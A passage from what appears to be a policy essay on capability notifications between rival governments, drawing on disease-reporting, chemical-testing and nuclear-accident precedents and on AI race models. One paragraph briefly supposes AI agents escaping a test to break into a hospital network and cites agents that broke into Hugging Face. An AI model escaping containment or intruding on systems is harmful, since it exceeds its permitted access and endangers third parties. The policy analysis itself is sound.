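| 20% | 0 | Anything above 0 |
| 30% | −4 | Above 4 |
| 50% | −12 | Above 12 |
| 90% | −28 | Above 28 |

Companies would willingly test models that are probably harmless but avoid testing those that are probably dangerous, so a report that most developers test most of their models would not be very reassuring.

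Companies can also test a model and hide the result. Suppose the authorities catch one in five companies that do this, and a company that is caught loses 100 in all. Testing and hiding any crossing then has an expected result of 8 − (0.3 × 0.2 × 100), or +2, which is better than reporting honestly or not testing. If the authorities raise the loss to 250, hiding gives −7, and the company's best choice is not to test. B hears nothing in either case, but a company that doesn't test doesn't know about the danger either. Heavy penalties for concealment therefore need to come with a penalty for not testing.

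*Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) reaches a related result for sellers who must compensate buyers if caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. Sellers disclose less often as the damages or the chance of getting caught rises. This may not carry over to AI, because a buyer who expects compensation can afford to pay more for an asset with an undisclosed estimate, whereas B would receive no compensation for a missing notice. But it is another reason not to assume that bigger penalties always produce more information.

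### What governments do about epidemics

Governments face a similar choice when a new disease appears. The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, require a government to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. Other governments may respond by closing their borders to the reporting country's goods and people.

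After Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours immediately banned Peruvian food. Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health and lost work (Malani and Laxminarayan, *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, 2007).

In their model, a government first decides how much to spend on looking for outbreaks and then whether to report what it finds. It reports if the help it expects from WHO would prevent more harm at home than the trade sanctions would cause. A government that expects reporting to hurt its country will also spend less on looking, because finding an outbreak is worth less to it.

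The later version, *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011), finds that sanctions based on the fear of an *undetected* outbreak encourage reporting, because a country that already suffers some sanctions while silent has less to lose by reporting. This supports treating untested models with suspicion. The paper also finds that better detection technology may not lead to more reports, because a more reliable report brings harsher sanctions. Better capability tests could similarly give A more to lose by notifying B, because B would take the notice more seriously.

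WHO can offer medical help but can't stop trading partners from imposing sanctions. A two-country agreement has an advantage here, because B would control much of both the reward and the punishment and could promise in advance how it would respond. B could not make that promise for its allies or for A's customers elsewhere.

China's failure with SARS was mainly one of reporting, so it is weak evidence that governments avoid looking for outbreaks. Health authorities in Guangdong told Beijing about unusual pneumonia cases in November 2002, but China did not tell WHO until early February. By May, the disease had infected 7,000 people in 30 countries.

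A country that promptly reports a danger can suffer for it. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021. Within days, Britain, the United States and many other countries restricted travel from southern Africa, and South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its skill at genetic sequencing. Dutch laboratories later found the variant in samples from 19 and 23 November, so it had reached Europe before South Africa's report. Countries imposed the restrictions even though, under the International Health Regulations, such measures should go no further than necessary. South African scientists still kept sequencing the virus afterward and reported more variants in 2022.

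The best statistical evidence comes from the reporting of meningitis. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated, at about $55 a dose. African governments had reason to fear that reporting cases would bring closer checks on their own pilgrims. In 1996, after another large outbreak, an international scheme began to supply subsidised vaccine to countries that reported outbreaks.

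*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) followed reporting in 54 African countries. Compared with the earlier trend, about 5% more of the countries stopped reporting meningitis each year under the Saudi rule. Once countries could get vaccine by reporting meningitis, about 6% more reported it each year. Measles reporting showed no such changes.

The evidence that the reward increased reporting is stronger than the evidence that the punishment reduced it. When the researchers used measles as a comparison, the increase under the vaccine scheme remained clear, but the earlier fall was only marginally significant. WHO also introduced a standard reporting method at about the same time as the scheme, which may explain part of the increase. The researchers warn that a study of this kind can't prove cause and effect.

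The fall was concentrated outside Africa's "meningitis belt", the 21 countries most prone to outbreaks. A government outside the belt could plausibly say it had no cases, while one inside it could not. The equivalent in AI would be a little-known developer with a specialised hacking model. People might believe such a developer if it said it didn't know whether its model could hack, but few would believe OpenAI if it said the same about its best model.

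### What manufacturers do about toxic chemicals

Chemical manufacturers resemble AI developers more closely, because they are private companies that decide whether to test products they want to sell. American law has long required them to report evidence that a chemical poses a substantial risk, but for most chemicals it did not require them to look for it.

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that not testing was the rational choice for manufacturers. A company that reported a worrying study could expect the regulator to demand more studies or restrict the product, while one that had done no tests had nothing to report and would probably avoid attention. Courts also required victims to prove that a chemical had caused their illness, which they could rarely do without the research that the manufacturer had not done.

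Wagner uses estimates that the National Research Council, an American scientific body, made in 1984.

| Kind of chemical | Number in the category | Share with no toxicity information |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and their ingredients | 1,815 | 25% |
| Pesticides and their ingredients | 3,350 | 38% |
| Food additives | 8,627 | 46% |
| Cosmetic ingredients | 3,410 | 56% |
| Other chemicals in commerce | 48,523 | 76% to 82%, depending on production |

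Manufacturers generally had to test drugs and pesticides before selling them, and these categories have the smallest gaps in testing. The law may not explain the whole difference, since people swallow drugs and would probably expect some testing anyway. But among the largely unregulated chemicals, those produced in large quantities had been tested no more often than the rest, so the chance that more people would be exposed did not by itself lead to more testing.

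These figures show that a duty to report did not lead to much testing, but not that it reduced testing, because companies had other reasons to test little. Tests for cancer cost $2 million to $4 million per chemical by 1996, and customers rarely rewarded a company for running them. The law also generally placed the costly burden of obtaining data about existing chemicals on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to GAO's *Chemical Regulation*, a review by the auditors of the American Congress.

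The evidence about penalties is more direct. Companies told the EPA that its very high fines discouraged them from going through old studies and reporting the worrying ones. They had an obvious interest in blaming the fines, but the agency took the complaint seriously enough to create a one-time programme that encouraged companies to audit their files (EPA, 1991).

### Has any AI developer avoided a test?

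Developers differ in how much they publish about dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, compared seven companies in its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index*. It found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for capabilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as biological or cyber terrorism. The other four were Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. The comparison is more than a year old, and some of them may have published more since.

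A company that publishes no test results may still have run tests. If it hasn't, it may have too few specialists or believe that its models are far below any threshold. Chinese companies also face different laws and customers. None of the seven companies had to notify a foreign government of anything, so a notification duty can't explain the difference between them.

The companies' own policies leave room for avoidance. Not all of the twelve policies METR compared commit to full elicitation or to a schedule of tests. A company without such commitments could put off a test or run a weak one without breaking its policy. Proving that a company had done so to avoid notification would require more evidence, perhaps an internal message telling staff to postpone a test until after a release. A sudden fall in testing when a duty came into force would also be suggestive, as the fall in meningitis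 reports was.

On 23 July 2026, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of its models for safety reasons. That explanation is credible, because Hugging Face had been broken into earlier that month and Anthropic had no duty to notify foreign governments that it could have been avoiding. But an outsider who saw only that testing had stopped could not have told whether Anthropic was being cautious or evading such a duty.

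An agreement should allow a company to pause tests it believes are unsafe. If the company had to test by a fixed date or pay a large fine, it might continue anyway. A's government could instead tell B that testing had stopped, explain why and set a date to resume. If the company kept using the model in the meantime, B would have good reason to treat the model as untested.

### Would developers test anyway?

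The main objection to this argument is that AI companies already have good reasons to test. They don't want their models to cause a disaster, they need to know what they are selling, and they may have to defend their decisions in court. The 10 in the worked example is a guess at how much these reasons are worth to the company. If testing were worth 15, the company would expect a net gain of 1 and would test even without a penalty.

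Events in 2026 support the objection to some extent. OpenAI rated both Astra and GPT-6 Cyber Critical, although its own policy attaches expensive duties to that finding. A company that sells tools to security researchers wants customers to know how well its model can hack. Anthropic also kept publishing findings after the June suspension, including the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

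In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) expect reporting to improve safety work. If developers had to share their evaluations, outside experts could check their claims, and less careful companies would have a reason to invest more in safety. This is plausible when a developer must report all its results, but less so when only bad results lead to a report.

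Commercial reasons to test are also weaker for some dangers than for others. Customers pay for a model that finds software flaws, but no legitimate customer wants one that helps novices make a pathogen. A company has no customers to reassure about a model it uses only internally. And to advertise a model's defensive skill, a company can measure how well it finds flaws without testing whether it can attack a hardened network unaided, the ability that might trigger a notice.

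Liability's effect on testing depends on when a company must pay. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a company that must pay for all the harm its product causes has a reason to learn about the risk, whether or not it must disclose what it finds. If it pays only when it was careless in making the product, a duty to disclose can still discourage testing. Courts may also struggle to connect a cyberattack with a particular AI model, much as they struggled to connect an illness with a chemical. The threat of a lawsuit would then do little to encourage testing.

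The leading companies would probably keep testing for cyber capabilities under a notification agreement. The agreement would be more likely to discourage biological tests, tests of internal models and testing by smaller developers.

### A duty to test

The most direct remedy is to make testing compulsory and use training compute to determine who must test. Polinsky and Shavell say that if a government could perfectly regulate how companies gather information, requiring them to disclose it would clearly be desirable. Wagner (2022) similarly argues in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* that liability rules must make corporations investigate widespread harms as well as disclose what they already know.

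Regulators rarely manage this perfectly, though. Polinsky and Shavell point out that American rules required bicycle makers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers had to expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but did not have to check whether the smoke was toxic. An AI developer could likewise use the smallest permitted token budget to run every cyber test on a list, and learn very little.

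The worked example shows why a duty to notify might discourage proper testing. Suppose a weak test costs 1, is worth 2 to the company and detects only a fifth of crossings. Its expected result is 2 − 1 − (0.3 × 0.2 × 40), or −1.4. If the company faced a penalty of 5 for not testing, it would choose the weak test over the proper one, which has an expected result of −4. A duty to test therefore has to specify how much effort the test requires as well as when it is due.

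Treating untested models as having crossed the threshold is a useful back-up, since B can do this without A's cooperation, but B has to know that the model exists. B also shouldn't count an untested model as a confirmed crossing, because it would then be reacting to dangers that nobody had found. It could assume that the model has crossed when protecting its own networks, and ask A for a test date.

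### Protecting companies and employees who report

A company that discovers late that its model has crossed a threshold should not face a worse penalty than one that never tested. An agreement could protect companies that report promptly after the discovery, even if the model had been in use for months. The protection should not cover a company that already knew and kept quiet, or one that missed a required test.

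The chemical industry offers an encouraging precedent. EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*, a record of cases under the American chemicals law, describes a settlement that limited HP's liability. HP then submitted nine reports of substantial risk, each of which would otherwise have led to a million-dollar enforcement action. After that case, and a change that let the EPA penalise more violations of the rule on notifying exports, the industry's trade association asked for a joint effort with the agency. Companies then disclosed more than 10,000 of their own violations of that rule. Combining leniency with a credible threat seems to have helped. But these companies were disclosing things they had already done or learned, so the precedent is better evidence about reporting than about testing.

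Employees could reveal a hidden result or report that a manager had cancelled a test. Polinsky and Shavell assume that an outside auditor can't find out whether a company has information, but that the state sometimes can, because it can compel people to testify. Whistleblowers would make it easier for the state to find out. California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to set up procedures for receiving reports from independent researchers, who might find a capability that the company had not looked for.

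Whistleblower rules would work much better against a company than against its government. An employee in country A can report a cancelled test to A's authorities, but telling country B could be a serious crime. If A's government preferred not to know, the report might go no further. If B had the right to ask about the required tests, A's government would at least have to find out whether they had been done, or lie.

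### Making a notice less costly

The other approach is to reduce what a company or government loses by sending a notice. In the worked example, cutting that loss from 40 to 20 changes the expected result of testing from −4 to +2, so the company would test even without a fine for not testing. The break-even loss is about 27. A smaller loss also reduces the incentive to hide a result, which a fine for not testing doesn't do.

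For epidemics, *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* (Laxminarayan and Malani, 2009) suggests offering more valuable medical help and limiting sanctions. B could similarly promise not to ban a company's products or impose other trade restrictions merely because A had sent a notice, while keeping the right to respond to an actual attack. The response to Omicron showed that frightened governments may ignore such limits, so the promise would be more believable if it were narrow and B expected to need the same treatment for its own models.

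Reciprocity could also reward countries for testing and sending notices. Under Kolt and colleagues' proposal, only developers that contribute safety information receive it from the others. Two governments could do the same, so that a country that sent no notices and reported no tests would stop receiving the other's warnings. This would be a weak incentive while one country was far ahead, because the leader would have little to learn from the other's notices.

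Rewards can also have unwanted effects. One Health Trust (2011) warns that making subsidies for disease surveillance conditional on reporting may lead countries to cut their own surveillance. A government that received help with testing in return for notices might likewise spend less on its own institute. Paying for every completed test, whatever the result, would avoid rewarding A only when it found something dangerous, and would give A's companies a reason to test models they expected to fail.

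## What should a rival be told, and would it make either side safer?

Country A should probably tell country B that a model has crossed a threshold, which dangerous field it concerns, how certain the finding is and what protects the model from theft and misuse. A should withhold how the company built the model and most of the dangerous material the tests produced. The notice would make both sides safer if B used the warning to repair its defences, but even a notice this short could be dangerous if B's leaders decided that they were slightly behind and could catch up by taking risks.

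### What B could do with the news

The clearest benefit is time to prepare. With provisional and confirmed notices, B would have heard about Astra 25 days before its release. B's officials could have spent those days making power companies install overdue software updates, disconnecting control systems that don't need the internet and putting more people on watch. They could not have replaced a grid's old equipment in that time, but these steps would have helped against later models too. Open-weight models tend to catch up within months, so B would also learn what criminals might soon download.

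O'Brien and colleagues write that after a similar warning at home, agencies could secure weak points, AI companies could restrict the model and develop countermeasures, and firms that rent out computing power could tighten security and check that customers follow the rules. In one of their hypothetical cases, a developer finds a dangerous cyber capability before release, and the developer and the government use it to protect critical infrastructure. B would get only part of this benefit, because A would be very unlikely to give its rival access to the model.

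News of a capability could also keep B from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose AI agents escape from a test in A and break into a hospital network in B, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. B's officials would probably suspect A's military if they didn't know that A's companies had such agents, but they would at least consider an accident if they had read a notice a month earlier. But A's spies could exploit this by attacking B and blaming the model. B would still need logs, and answers through the incident channel, to find out what had happened.

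A prompt notice would also show that A's government knows what its companies have built, since A could send one only if a company had tested its model and reported the result. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, gives a related argument for companies sharing their plans before training starts. A government that first learns of a powerful model from a company's blog post has to respond in a hurry and may overreact. Belfield is mostly concerned with the developer's home government, but a rival government caught by surprise has more ways to overreact.

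### How the news could do harm

B's leaders might respond to a notice by racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could tolerate a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for this worry. People in a simulated race chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind that increased their own risk, and those who fell behind became less careful. The players were individuals in a game, though, and each endangered only themselves, whereas an AI disaster in B could also hurt A.

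B's researchers would also learn from the notice that the capability is possible. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that states hide new technology partly because even demonstrating that it works could intensify competition. Rivals can also take a hint from silence. American physicists began to conceal their work on nuclear fission around 1940, and in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov warned Stalin after noticing that American journals no longer published on the subject. In Astra's case, a notice would have given away very little about what is possible, because OpenAI had already disclosed the capability publicly. The problem is much more serious for a model that the company has kept secret.

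A notice would also help B's intelligence service identify which of A's largest models was worth stealing, which it would otherwise have to guess. The company should therefore tighten its protection of the weights before the notice goes out. A 72-hour deadline allows enough time for this if the company has prepared.

The worst possibility is that B attacks first. Emery-Xu and colleagues review earlier work on why a state might attack a rival whose new technology threatens to shift the balance of power. In one model, the strong state's estimate of how soon its rival will finish arming predicts such an attack better than the fact that the rival is arming. This is a good reason to leave forecasts out of a notice. If A announced that a model would cross the threshold in two months, B would have two months to try to prevent that by attacking. Once the model exists, the company can copy it to several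 places, and bombing one data centre would achieve much less.

The notice should also leave out where the company trained or runs the model. Belfield would give a training cluster's full location only to trusted recipients, such as the home government, if publishing it increased the risk of attack. Leaving out the location would protect smaller sites more than the largest ones, which are becoming hard to hide. Belfield notes that a one-gigawatt site makes economic sense only for training a frontier model, and that satellites can often show its power supply.

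### Does knowing a rival's capability make a race more dangerous?

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that it often does. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If it doesn't work, everyone suffers a disaster.

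A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins and its AI works. Here *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the result is simple:

Leader's safety = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose the leader's advantage in capability over the second team (Δ) is 0.3 and enmity is 0.6. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.5. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its safety to just under 0.2, and winning would then be worth just under 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × (1 − 0.6), which is also 0.2, so the second team has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by lowering its safety enough to overtake. With an advantage of only 0.06 and the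 same enmity, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster would be 90%.

The next table applies the paper's formulas to two teams. A larger µ means that ability matters more and cutting corners matters less.

| Enmity | µ | Disaster if neither team knows any capability | Disaster if each knows only its own | Disaster if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
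| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row of the table, disaster is least likely when neither side knows anyone's capability, including its own, but governments that test their models will know their own. If they exchanged notices, each would also know the other's. That makes disaster more likely in two rows, less likely in one, and equally likely in the other. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge the decrease, which occurs when enmity is low and capability matters little.

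The main result holds because a team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so a reckless team wins only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, a strong leader also takes risks if its rival is close behind. As µ grows, the two teams are close in capability more often than they are both weak.

Emery-Xu and colleagues kept most of these assumptions for a race between two states, but added luck. A higher score improves a state's chance of winning by an amount that depends on how *decisive* the race is, whereas in the earlier model the highest score always wins. They found that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In the example they plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, private knowledge becomes safer roughly where a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins 95%.

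As luck matters more, a state gains less from cutting corners, and two states that know they are close become careful faster than states that are guessing about each other. Public knowledge can also show a state that it is too far behind for a gamble to be worthwhile. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races, similarly finds that a laggard that is not very capable or is only moderately hostile avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

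It is hard to know how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when a new technology improves on an existing one and its developers know what to do next. AI companies often improve models by known methods, such as adding training compute, which suggests a decisive race. But both of these race models assume a single prize, and the AI race has continued since Astra crossed a threshold. A government that expects many more rounds has less reason to risk everything to win this one.

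### What changes when each side can respond?

In both of these models, each side chooses its level of safety once, so neither can respond to what the other does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. If the most advanced AI model gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

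Information about a rival's progress can deter cheating, because a firm that sees its rival racing can race too. But if a firm sees only the models its rival has released, the rival can race in secret for as long as it keeps new models internal. Suppose safety research advances at half the maximum speed of development, and models stay internal for six months. A firm that was supposed to keep pace with safety research could then gain an extra three months of full-speed progress before anyone responded.

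Shorter delays in learning about a rival's progress make restraint possible only when the risk of disaster is moderate. If the risk is low, the firms race whatever they know, and if it is high enough, they can hold back even with long delays. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by tracking internal models. Notices between governments might do the same if they covered models before release.

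More information doesn't always help, even when firms can respond to it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers firms that can stop for good but are unsure whether their rival would ever stop. If news of a stop travels slowly, both may race until disaster. But at intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster news can make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Much faster news makes early stopping possible again.

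The papers therefore disagree mainly because they let the players do different things with the information. Learning that A is close may be dangerous if B can only decide how much safety to sacrifice, but the same knowledge can support restraint if A and B can both slow down and watch each other. From a capability notice alone, B would learn that A has moved forward but would get no promise that A will wait. So the more hopeful results would apply best if the two governments had also agreed to limit something, and the US–China channel contains no such limit.

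### Missiles, satellites and a secret bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their theory with past races. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States, which already believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had built more than 1,000. An accurate notice could well have reduced American fears, because the truth was much less frightening than the estimates.

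In another case, accurate news caused a race. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent, but he gave it priority after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. The United States launched its own four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals.

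These cases give the theory some support, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, and the cases partly overlap. A modified Soviet missile launched Sputnik, so the same rocket was evidence in both the missile race and the space race. Races can also start because a government overestimates its rival. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to support nuclear research, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

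How a rival reacts to a notice depends on what it already believes. If its officials think the notifying country has a model that could shut down their whole power grid, a notice about a less capable model might calm them. If they think the country's models are harmless, the same notice will probably alarm them. The notifying country should also avoid exaggerating, since the rival may build to match the claimed capabilities rather than the real ones.

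### Four levels of detail

A notice could contain more or less detail, and each addition would help B's defenders and B's own AI programme in different ways.

| What A tells B | What B's defenders gain | What B's developers, spies or hackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| A model has crossed the threshold in a named field, provisionally or definitely | A reason to prepare, and some idea of where | Proof that it is possible, and a target for theft |
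| Which safeguards are in place | A better idea of who could misuse the model | Clues to weak points, if the description is too exact |
| Which tests the company used, and the results | A way to judge the finding and compare it with B's models | A goal to aim for, and perhaps ways to improve B's models |
| The flaws, attack methods or other details that defenders need | Specific repairs | A usable weapon against anyone who has not made the repairs |

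The first level should be compulsory, since without it there is no notice. The second could cover whether customers can use the model and whether the company has restricted access to the weights. Belfield suggests that companies say publicly whether their security is good enough to meet their commitments, but give details of the measures only to trusted recipients. A notice to a rival could similarly state whether security is good enough without detailing the measures.

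At the third level, A could safely name a test from the agreed list and give the score. The prompts and scaffolding that produced the score are more sensitive, because B's companies could use them to improve the performance of their own models. A description detailed enough to let B reproduce the finding might therefore also help B reproduce the capability.

Kolt and colleagues sort information about frontier models by who should receive it. A developer's own government would get nearly everything, including training methods, computing plans and upcoming training runs. Competing developers and independent experts would get information about risks and safeguards, such as test results, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities, but not the details of how the company builds its models. A rival government should probably get no more than a competing developer would. Kolt and colleagues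 concede that information about safeguards is hard to separate from information about how models are built, because a method for making a model follow instructions reliably is both a safeguard and an improvement to the model.

They also want governments that receive reports to have good information security, technical competence, the means to act, and independence. B might have the first three, but A can't expect B to act impartially on A's secrets. Excellent security in B would keep a notice away from criminals, but it wouldn't stop B's own military from reading it.

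The proposal by O'Brien and colleagues has the same problem. They borrow from *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, the practice of telling those who can fix a software flaw before telling the public. The coordinating office they propose can choose which domestic agencies count as defenders, but A can't control who reads a notice sent to B, and the agency that protects B's networks may work closely with the people who attack A's.

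For cyber capabilities, A can deliver much of the fourth level without sending B a list of flaws. The company in A can report the flaws to the software's makers, who then publish fixes for computers in both countries. A's notice would only have to tell B's officials to install the fixes urgently. The Chinese rules on undisclosed flaws also allow this route in the other direction, since a Chinese laboratory may report a flaw to the foreign maker of the affected product.

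This method may make computers that receive updates late less safe, because hackers can study a repair to work out the flaw it fixes. Old industrial equipment may never receive an update. If a flaw is in software that only B's government uses, the company in A would have to tell B about it directly or leave it unfixed.

Biology has no equivalent of the software maker, so naming a dangerous organism or method could help an attacker long before anyone had a vaccine. In O'Brien and colleagues' biological example, people improve a freely available design tool until it significantly helps users design pathogens. Reporting then allows governments to follow progress and develop countermeasures gradually. A could tell B that such help was now available and suggest general precautions, such as better screening of synthetic DNA orders, without describing what the model had designed.

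### What nuclear accidents can teach

Governments have already agreed on a minimum notice for nuclear accidents that affect other countries. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986, Swedish monitors detected the radiation before the Soviet government announced the accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had guidelines on which events to report, but five months after the explosion governments adopted a binding convention, which came into force a month later.

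According to the IAEA, states must report accidents at the facilities and activities listed in the convention if radiation may cross a border and affect another state's safety. They notify the agency and tell the affected states directly or through the agency. They may also report other nuclear accidents under the convention. The five recognised nuclear powers declared that they would voluntarily apply it to all their nuclear activities.

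The required information includes four items that would translate fairly well into a capability notice:

| In the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* | In a capability notice |
|---|---|
| Time, nature and, where appropriate, exact location of the accident | Date of the finding and the dangerous field, without a location |
| Facility or activity involved | The tested version of the model, perhaps under a code name |
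| Assumed or established cause | Whether the finding is provisional or confirmed |
| Foreseeable development of the accident | Whether the company plans to release the model, and when |

States need only provide the information they have at the time, so they can report an assumed cause before anyone has proved it. Similarly, A could send a provisional notice before it had confirmed a crossing. The convention requires the alert "forthwith" and further details "promptly", but it sets no deadline in hours. Two rivals would be wise to agree on one, because otherwise A could claim that a notice it sent a month later was as prompt as possible.

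But an accident is much easier to report than a capability. Other countries can detect the radiation that reaches them, whether or not the government admits to the accident. A capability stays on the company's computers, where B may never discover it, so A has more to gain from keeping quiet. An accident report is also mostly useful for protection. Knowing which way a radioactive cloud is moving helps a neighbour decide whom to keep indoors, but it doesn't help it build a reactor. Some information about an AI model, by contrast, could help B imitate it.

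An accident also leaves the reporting country worse off, while a dangerous capability makes A more powerful, so B's officials would reasonably wonder whether a notice was a warning or a threat. At a minimum, A could use a fixed form for every notice, written in advance by technical staff from both countries, so that neither government could add a threat to it.

### Does a leader share?

President Trump holds that a leader does not share, and most early notices would come from the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that his administration has also cited the risk of losing ground to competitors when arguing against regulation. That risk is a strong argument against giving China test methods or lists of flaws, but a weaker one against telling it that a model has crossed a threshold.

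The United States could not keep a threshold crossing secret for long. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. American companies also announce many of their crossings. DeepSeek and Zhipu AI published much less about dangerous capabilities in 2025 than American companies did, so Washington might learn more from an honest Chinese notice than Beijing would from an American one.

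Several American specialists think talks could serve American interests. Chris McGuire saw dialogue as a way to build confidence, while Paul Triolo wants domestic reporting first. A short notice with little technical content would be compatible with both views, though neither was endorsing capability notices.

Some on the Chinese side have called for managing AI risks jointly. Sun Chenghao's argument from shared vulnerabilities, for example, would support the two countries telling each other about dangerous capabilities. But China would probably insist on equal duties, and it might suspect that a notice about an American cyber model was meant to intimidate. Promising to send the same notice about a Chinese model would not remove that suspicion while Chinese models lagged behind American ones.

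The leading country could also get something in return. *The IAEA Solution* analyses pacts in which the lagging country agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer because both sides do better by keeping it. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out a similar bargain in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons get help with peaceful nuclear technology. For AI, Washington could offer better methods for containing agents during tests, which would also protect Americans from Chinese accidents. But the danger could grow if those methods let a Chinese laboratory develop stronger models with more confidence.

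### Building up the exchange in stages

Scher and colleagues propose a much more ambitious agreement than an exchange of notices. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards *superintelligence*, AI far better than people at every mental task. The agreement would ban training above 10^24 operations and require the coalition to approve and monitor training between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

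Under this plan, each government would learn about many of the other's training runs before they started. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead. They think the agreement is worth these drawbacks because they regard the race to superintelligence as a threat to human survival. They also admit that the political will for the agreement doesn't exist, and they set out stages that would lead to it gradually.

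Under the halt, both countries would have stopped training more powerful models, so B could not lawfully respond to bad news by speeding up. A notification agreement would not prevent that, which is a reason to begin by sharing less information than Scher and colleagues eventually want both sides to have.

Such an agreement could still grow in stages. The two governments might start by sharing the field, the date and the strength of the finding. If a year passed without either side misusing a notice, they could add a standard description of safeguards. They could exchange test methods after their institutes had compared results on an open-weight model. A leak or an attack would justify going back a stage without closing the channel.

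### Telling allies first, or everyone

A could also tell its allies before B, or publish the finding for everyone.

| Who hears first | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| B alone | Few people can leak the news | Allies are unprepared and may resent learning later |
| Allies, then B | Friendly networks get a head start | B may take the delay as preparation for an attack |
| Everyone at once | All defenders can act, and nobody can deny having heard | Criminals and other states get the same hint |

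Allies have a good claim to early notice, because they would have to defend their networks against the model if thieves copied it. A could also share its test methods more safely with them than with B. But a long head start might provoke B. If B discovered that ten of A's allies had spent three weeks strengthening their networks before B was told, its officials could reasonably suspect that A was about to use the model. Ten governments would also find it hard to keep the secret.

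Publication avoids the appearance of a private threat and helps countries outside the agreement. Similarly, under the nuclear convention, the IAEA passes each notice to all the parties and to any other states that may be affected. A cyber capability could affect any country with an internet connection. Publication is also simplest when the company wants to announce its finding anyway, as OpenAI did with Astra.

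If the model were secret, publication would spread the hint most widely. A could instead tell its allies and B on the same day, send each only the detail they needed, and publish later, once software makers had fixed the worst flaws. The allies' institutes might need the full test methods to check the finding, while B would get the fixed form and a phone number for questions.
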